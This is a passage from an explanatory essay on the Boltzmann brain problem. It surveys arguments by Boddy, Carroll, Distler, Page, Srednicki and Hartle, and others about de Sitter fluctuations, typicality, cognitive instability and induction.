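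Boddy and colleagues address a gap in this reasoning. A region can look static when described without its surroundings and still contain changing processes. They reply that the full state of de Sitter space is known. Every vibration of a field inside the horizon is paired with one outside, and nothing disturbs the pairing because the two sides cannot interact.

Our universe is still approaching this state. Matter and radiation leave through the horizon, and for heavy enough fields the remaining disturbances shrink by a factor of e about every 12 billion years. Some brains could form in the meantime, but their number would be finite and presumably tiny. Decay to a lower-energy vacuum would still occur because it produces entropy, but the reverse jump to a higher-energy vacuum would not.

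The argument might seem to also rule out the quantum fluctuations during early inflation to which cosmologists trace galaxies. Boddy and colleagues answer that inflation ended by filling space with hot particles, which acted as a measuring device and turned the spread of possible values into actual differences in density.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that disturbances that cross the horizon never return, which requires an infinite number of independent quantum states. Ordinary quantum field theory has infinitely many. But if the horizon's entropy of 10¹²² measures the total number of states, that number is finite, disturbances eventually return, and brains form after all. An additional vacuum with exactly zero energy would make the number infinite again. In the 2013 result for the causal patch, by contrast, a far vacuum of zero energy did not help unless decay was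 fast. Boddy and colleagues leave out vacua with negative energy, which the Higgs field probably has, so their argument does not settle what happens to our vacuum if the number of states is finite.

Second, the argument assumes Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which the quantum state is all there is and never collapses. In theories where the state collapses at random, Boddy and colleagues expect real fluctuations even in equilibrium. In Bohmian mechanics, where particles or fields have definite values guided by the quantum state, those values might change even when the state is static. Tumulka (2018), in *The Problem of Boltzmann Brains and How Bohmian Mechanics Helps Solve It*, found that for a simple field the values gradually stop changing. A brain-shaped arrangement could exist, but it could not change in the complicated ways that thinking requires.

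Even supporters of many worlds disagree about the 2014 argument. Tumulka reports that David Wallace, a leading advocate of the interpretation, rejects the claim that nothing happens in a stationary state, but does not give Wallace's reasons. Boddy and colleagues mention one way to resist that claim, which is to treat one part of a static state as a clock and ask how the rest correlates with its readings. If those correlations count as events, huge numbers of Boltzmann brains exist at every moment. Boddy and colleagues object that this would also fill ordinary flat space with brains, although flat space has no temperature. That is a reason to distrust the clock picture, but their argument still needs to explain which parts of a static quantum state contain observers.

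### A universe that repeats

If the number of quantum states is finite, the universe must eventually return close to any earlier state, but Boltzmann brains would normally appear many times before it does. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, found an exception when all the energy differences are whole-number multiples of some smallest amount ω. Each component of a quantum state oscillates at a frequency set by its energy, so in this case every component returns to its starting point after a time T = 2π/ω, and history repeats exactly. T can be far shorter than the usual time for a chance return, so a universe that starts at very low entropy can return to that state before many brains have formed.

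They simulated a system with 111 independent states, grouped into classes of 1, 10 and 100, and started it in the class with one state. In each period, its entropy rose quickly, stayed near the maximum with small dips, then plunged back to zero at the end. In a universe like this, the plunge would be a Big Crunch followed by a new Big Bang, and most observers would live near it, as ordinary observers do.

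For ordinary observers to outnumber brains, T must be less than about exp(10⁶⁶) in any familiar unit of time. Carroll and colleagues suggest a lower limit on T of about 10¹⁰ years, which corresponds to an ω equal to the energy of a photon whose wavelength equals the width of the horizon. If ω is some ordinary energy divided by the number of quantum states, T is about exp(10¹²²), and brains outnumber ordinary observers. So the model needs an ω that is tiny but vastly larger than that value.

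The model also needs the special energies and the low-entropy start, and Carroll and colleagues write that they "have no idea" why nature should have either. They have not yet worked out how to translate the model's abstract states into space and time. The model shows that a finite universe could avoid Boltzmann brains without vacuum decay, but because of these gaps it gives little reason to think that ours does.

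## Whether a future decay can bear on what we should believe now

Even if ΛCDM predicts endless Boltzmann brains unless the vacuum decays, we need a further argument to count this against the theory, because the brains would form in the remote future and contradict no measurement. Physicists have offered two such arguments, and an objection that refutes one often does not refute the other.

### Typicality and cognitive instability

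Don Page's argument relies on a typicality assumption, which is the assumption that we should reason as if picked at random from some class of observers. In outline, Page (2009), in *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe*, argues:

1. If the universe lasts forever, brains make nearly all the observations in it.
2. We should treat our own observations as a random pick from all observations.
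3. Nearly all brains observe disorder, but we observe order.
4. Our observations would therefore be wildly improbable in an eternal universe, so they count heavily against one.

Carroll says this standard argument is not quite correct. An eternal universe also contains vast numbers of fluctuations with exactly our memories and surroundings. If we compare ourselves only with them, the order we see is no evidence that we aren't fluctuations ourselves, because they all see it too.

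Carroll argues instead that such a theory is cognitively unstable, an idea that comes from the philosopher David Albert. Carroll used it briefly in the 2013 blog post and developed it in the 2017 essay:

1. If the universe lasts forever, nearly all observers with exactly our memories and surroundings are random fluctuations.
2. We should think ourselves equally likely to be any of these observers.
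3. A fluctuation's memories and records are not evidence about the wider world.
4. Our whole case for the theory consists of memories and records.
5. Anyone who accepts the theory must therefore conclude that they have no good reason to accept it.

Carroll admits that this does not show that the theory is false. To reject it, he adds that we should give such theories a prior probability of zero or nearly zero, partly on the pragmatic ground that we can't do science while doubting all our evidence. He is rejecting the whole cosmology, not only the idea that we are Boltzmann brains within it.

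A commenter on Carroll's blog post objected to this last step, arguing that no law of physics guarantees us reliable knowledge. The commenter pointed out that computers might one day run billions of simulated minds with false memories, and that we would not conclude from this that physics forbids them. Another reader replied that anyone who wants to do science has to care whether knowledge is possible. That is a reason to act as if our records are sound, but a weaker reason to expect a particular fate for the universe.

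### Distler's objections

Three days after Boddy and Carroll submitted their paper, the physicist Jacques Distler (2013) called the proposal "plainly nuts" in *Zombies*. Distler asked how a transition that may or may not happen billions of years from now could affect anything we measure today.

A future decay bears on what we should believe now because it changes how many observers share our experiences. A brain that forms in the remote future may remember living in 2013, so our memories of 2013 do not rule out that we are in the remote future. If the vacuum decays soon enough, no such brains will form, so we cannot be one of them. Neither argument requires the decay to affect the present, which it cannot do.

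Distler also compared the reasoning to the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that humanity will not last long. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If 10¹⁴ eventually live, a randomly chosen person has one chance in a thousand of being among the first 10¹¹, so our being among them supposedly counts against such a long future. Distler parodied the argument by reasoning that a typical human should live in the future and asking, "So why don't I have a rocket car?" He considers the inference nonsensical or wrong under every theory of probability.

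The comparison fits Page's argument, and he embraced it by subtitling his 2009 paper "A Cosmic Doomsday Argument". Carroll replied in the comments under Distler's post, saying only that the paper and his own blog post had explained why his and Boddy's reasoning was different. The main difference is which observers are counted. People born in the thirtieth century will know that they were, so their number has no bearing on whether our own records are reliable, whereas the brains in Carroll's argument have exactly the same data as we do.

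### Waiting to see whether we vanish

Distler's most substantial objection was that a Boltzmann brain problem solves itself within moments. Let δ be the prior probability that you are an ordinary observer, and let ε be the chance that a brain lasts one more microsecond. If you are still there after n microseconds, the probability that you are a brain is

Pₙ = εⁿ(1 − δ) / [δ + εⁿ(1 − δ)].

Each step you survive multiplies the odds of being a brain by ε, so after about log δ/log ε steps you are more likely not to be one. Distler thought this would happen very quickly even if δ were far smaller than ε.

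It depends on how small δ is. In *Against the "Still Here" Reply to the Boltzmann Brains Problem* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel supposed that there are 10^(10¹⁰⁰) Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, and that a brain has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of staying coherent for ten seconds. If you count to ten and nothing happens, you should still be virtually certain that you are a brain. With these numbers, Distler's formula requires 10¹⁰⁰/100 = 10⁹⁸ steps of ten seconds each, and only about 4×10¹⁶ such steps have passed since the Big Bang. In an eternal universe that produces brains without limit, δ is zero and the odds never change.

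The formula also assumes that a fluctuation has the same chance of being destroyed at each step. That is roughly right for a bare brain in empty space but not for a larger fluctuation. By the estimate used earlier for a one-kilogram brain, fluctuations with the mass of the Sun are suppressed by a factor of about exp(−10¹⁰⁰). A universe that lasts for exp(10¹²²) years would still contain about exp(10¹²²) of them, and some would include planets whose inhabitants could pass Distler's test for a very long time.

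Schwitzgebel also objects that remembering a count to ten doesn't show that you existed throughout it, because a brain could form at the end of the count with that memory already in place. Carroll makes the same point in an imaginary dialogue. A sceptic looks at the radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, looks again and finds it still there. The reply is that in a fluctuating universe, nearly everyone who remembers making this check is a fluctuation too. The test assumes that our memory of the last few seconds is reliable, which is the point in dispute.

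### Humans, Jovians and photocopies

Even if survival can't prove that we are ordinary observers, it may still be evidence about which cosmology is true. Whether it is evidence depends on how we locate ourselves among our copies.

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki challenged Page's use of typicality with an example about Jupiter. Suppose one theory predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans, and another predicts that no such Jovians exist. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from the solar system's intelligent beings, our being human counts strongly against the first theory. In Carroll's version, the two theories start out equally likely and the first predicts 10¹² Jovians. The typicality assumption then cuts the probability that Jovians exist from 50% to under 1%, even though nobody has looked for them.

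Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for reasoning as if we had been picked at random from a pool of observers, when no physical process picked us. They point out that they are both human, yet it would plainly be wrong to penalize a theory twice for making humans rare. They propose judging a theory only by the probability it gives that our data exist at least once.

In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) replied that a theory's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one. Hartle and Srednicki's rule violates this requirement in a large universe. If some regions look red and others blue, somebody almost certainly sees red and somebody almost certainly sees blue, so the two probabilities add up to almost two. The rule also makes nearly every theory of a large universe fit the data equally well, as Srednicki and Hartle (2009) acknowledged in *Science in a Very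 Large Universe*.

Their 2009 paper therefore added what they call a xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. It is the set of probabilities that a theory's user assigns to being each of the copies that share our data. If ξ_A is the probability of being copy A, the probability that we will see some result q is

P(q) = Σ ξ_A × P(copy A sees q).

A physical theory supplies the second factor but not ξ_A, because nothing in its laws or initial state singles out one copy as us. In the short version of their argument, *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), Srednicki and Hartle treat this as a general feature of science in a large universe. Observations can test the theory and the distribution only together.

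Srednicki applied this to the dispute in the comments under Distler's post. Suppose a cosmology predicts many brains with our data, and we assume that we are equally likely to be any of the copies. Our survival for another microsecond is then strong evidence against the combination of the cosmology and the assumption, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which of the two to reject. Carroll rejects the cosmology, and Distler rejects the assumption. Srednicki found neither choice compelling but leaned toward Distler's.

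Distler answered that the distribution is just another prior, and that a good prior lets new data lead to the right answer as fast as possible. By that standard, we should assume from the start that we are ordinary. A commenter named Andrew objected that a prior should express what we knew before the data arrived. Andrew has the stronger argument, because the prior that leads to the right answer fastest is always the one that already assumes that answer.

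### Three rules applied to one case

An example shows how much the choice matters. Cosmology A contains ten ordinary observers with our data. Cosmology B contains the same ten, plus a million Boltzmann brains with our data, of which 1,000 last another second. The two cosmologies are equally plausible apart from their numbers of observers. After one second, we still exist.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the set of observers with whom we compare ourselves. Here the class is everyone with our data. Survival was certain in A, but only 1,010 of 1,000,010 observers survive in B, so having survived the past second favours A by about 1,000 to 1.

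Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were randomly picked from all possible observers, so a cosmology gets more weight the more observers it contains. The odds then start at 100,001 to 1 in favor of B, and survival reduces them to 101 to 1.

If we instead give all the weight to ordinary observers, survival was certain in both cosmologies and we learn nothing.

| Rule | Before the second | After the second | Once every brain is gone |
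|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Even | A by 990 to 1 | A by 100,001 to 1 |
| Self-indication | B by 100,001 to 1 | B by 101 to 1 | Even |
| Ordinary observers only | Even | Even | Even |

Distler's conclusion that brains can't help us choose between cosmologies therefore holds under two of the rules, though under one of them, self-indication, it holds only after the brains have died out. The example favors Distler because it leaves out new brains that form with a memory of the extra second.

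The reference class matters as much as the rule. If we add to B a billion brains that experience only static, they make no difference when the class is everyone with our data. But when the class is all observers, only about one in a thousand of B's observers has our data, so self-sampling favours A by 1,000 to 1 before any time passes. This is a simplified version of Page's argument, and it has the same defect as the argument about Jupiter.

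The 2016 paper *Apocalypse Now?* defends wide classes of observers with thought experiments. If you had amnesia and forgot where you were born, you would presumably think a populous country more likely than a small one. The paper extends this reasoning to people on colonised planets, and then to observers generally. But the amnesiac could, for all they know, be any of the people they are considering. That supports equal probabilities among observers with the same data, and it's a further step to include observers whose data we know to be different from ours.

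Self-indication removes the Jovian problem because, as Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) show in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, the extra weight it gives to a populous solar system can cancel the penalty for our being human. Carroll resists self-indication with an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If two theories predict no Boltzmann brains and differ only in how many ordinary observers they predict, self-indication would let a "presumptuous philosopher" declare the one with more observers almost certainly true without doing any experiment.

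Carroll adopts a rule adapted from the statistician Radford Neal: use all our data, then assign equal probabilities to everyone who shares it. The rule excludes Jovians, who don't share our data, but still includes the Boltzmann brains that do. Carroll considers it cheating to give all the weight to ordinary observers, because that depends on whether an observer's apparent past really happened, which no observer can check.

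Srednicki and Hartle accept that we may be Boltzmann brains. They defend assigning unequal probabilities to the observers we might be, because this yields definite predictions that later observations can confirm. But a cosmology without Boltzmann brains predicts the same orderly future, so confirming those predictions does not favour a cosmology that includes them. Srednicki and Hartle depart from equal probabilities only for Boltzmann brains. Scientists still have to assume that their own laboratory experiment is typical, since in a large enough universe some copies of any experiment give misleading results by chance.

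### Page's cosmic doomsday

Even if we accept the typicality argument, our existence does not explain why the vacuum should decay as fast as required, a coincidence that Page noted in 2006. In one mechanism he considered, the decay rate depends on the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical particle, and that mass has to be right to within about 0.6%.

Page also worried that, if our universe is one region of a multiverse, another region could last forever and produce an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains even if ours decayed quickly. Those brains would then outnumber ordinary observers in the multiverse as a whole. A top quark mass of 178 GeV would not solve this problem unless decay were fast enough in every region where brains can form.

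Page's tentative answer to the coincidence was a new way of weighting observations, called 4-volume averaging. For each possible history h of the universe, one takes its quantum probability P(h), multiplies it by the number of times N(h) that an observation occurs in it, and divides by the history's total space-time volume V(h). The weight of the observation is the sum over all histories:

p = Σ P(h) N(h)/V(h).

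Dividing the number of observers by the space-time volume gives less weight to long, empty futures. Page compared a universe that decays after 28 billion years with one that lasts long enough for Boltzmann brains to dominate. In the short history, 10¹¹ humans in a region 14 billion light years across and 14 billion years long give about e^(−536) observers per unit of space-time volume, in Planck units. In the long history, Page put the density of brains at roughly e^(−10⁴²). The short history therefore gets more weight unless the long one is more than about e^(10⁴²) times as probable. Under this rule, we should expect such a decay even if it requires a finely tuned rate, provided that it is possible at all.

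Page was "still rather sceptical" that the rule is right. Quantum theory normally gives probabilities for the state of a system at a given time, and it is unclear how to assign them to whole histories. The rule also seems to make a false prediction. The easiest way to get a short-lived universe is a slightly negative cosmological constant, which makes space recollapse without any tuned decay. Page admitted that, before astronomers measured the constant, the rule would have led people to predict a negative value. The measured value is positive, and Page had no explanation for the mismatch.

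### Induction instead of counting

Several recent papers reject the idea that we should decide what to believe by counting brains. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the case for being a Boltzmann brain is circular. It relies on the laws of physics and our present data. But laws relate events at different times, so we can learn them only from records of the past. If those records are reliable, we are not Boltzmann brains, and if they are unreliable, we have no reason to believe the laws on which the argument depends.

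This is close to Carroll's own premises, but Rovelli and Wolpert use the circularity to dismiss the idea that we are Boltzmann brains, and do not discuss whether the number of brains a cosmology predicts can rule it out. A defender of Carroll can accept the circularity and still argue that if we trust our records, and infer from them a cosmology in which nearly everyone with such records is wrong to trust them, we need a reason to think that we are the exception. Assuming that our records are reliable in effect gives all the weight to ordinary observers, which brings us back to Srednicki's choice.

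Rovelli and Wolpert also describe a fluctuation that avoids the circularity. If the universe had fluctuated into a low-entropy state exactly 500 years ago, memories and laboratory records made since then would be reliable. They set this possibility aside because no data could confirm or refute it. Carroll does not need to exclude such cases for his argument, because they are exponentially rarer than brains that formed a moment ago.

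Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) go further in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, concluding that there is "no reason to judge a model by its prevalence of BBs". They see the difficulty as an old problem of induction. Any sequence of past observations is logically compatible with any continuation, so someone with no prior preference among continuations should expect the order around them to break down, even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. Knowing the laws of physics without having to infer them would not help someone who still considered every state of the universe equally likely, because nearly all those states are in equilibrium.

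Their remedy is a prior that favours patterns a short computer program can generate. Observers with this prior expect tomorrow to resemble today, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Markus Müller draws the same conclusion in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a paper written as a debate. He holds that you are a pattern of information, and that it is a mistake to ask which physical copy of it is you. On this view, the probability of your next experience depends on how simply it continues the pattern, not on how many copies are about to disintegrate.

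Kelvin McQueen, the other author, disagrees. He argues that the pattern is supposed to include information you are not conscious of. In a Boltzmann brain, this might include traces of the chaos outside, which would make disintegration the simplest continuation. Müller answers that a random fluctuation is almost uncorrelated with its surroundings, so it would carry no such traces. McQueen also objects that without selves located in a world, it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. Both agree that this needs more work.

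Someone who thinks that we are physical objects at a definite place and time can reply that, in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, nearly everyone who follows the simplicity rule from exactly our starting point is about to be wrong. Following the rule means ignoring this, and a defender of Carroll can fairly ask why we should, when the information comes from the cosmology we are assessing. Müller avoids the question by denying that we are any of the physical copies, which is a lot to accept in order to keep a cosmological model.

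Carroll's near-zero prior for cosmologies dominated by Boltzmann brains is harder to defend. Schwitzgebel, who is sympathetic to the instability argument, observes that the argument works only against high confidence. Someone who is 99% sure of being a Boltzmann brain should be 99% sure that their evidence for this is unreliable, but someone who thinks it 0.1% likely can keep nearly all their trust in their evidence, so their position is stable. Cognitive instability therefore limits how strongly anyone can believe in such a cosmology, but it does not require them to rule it out.
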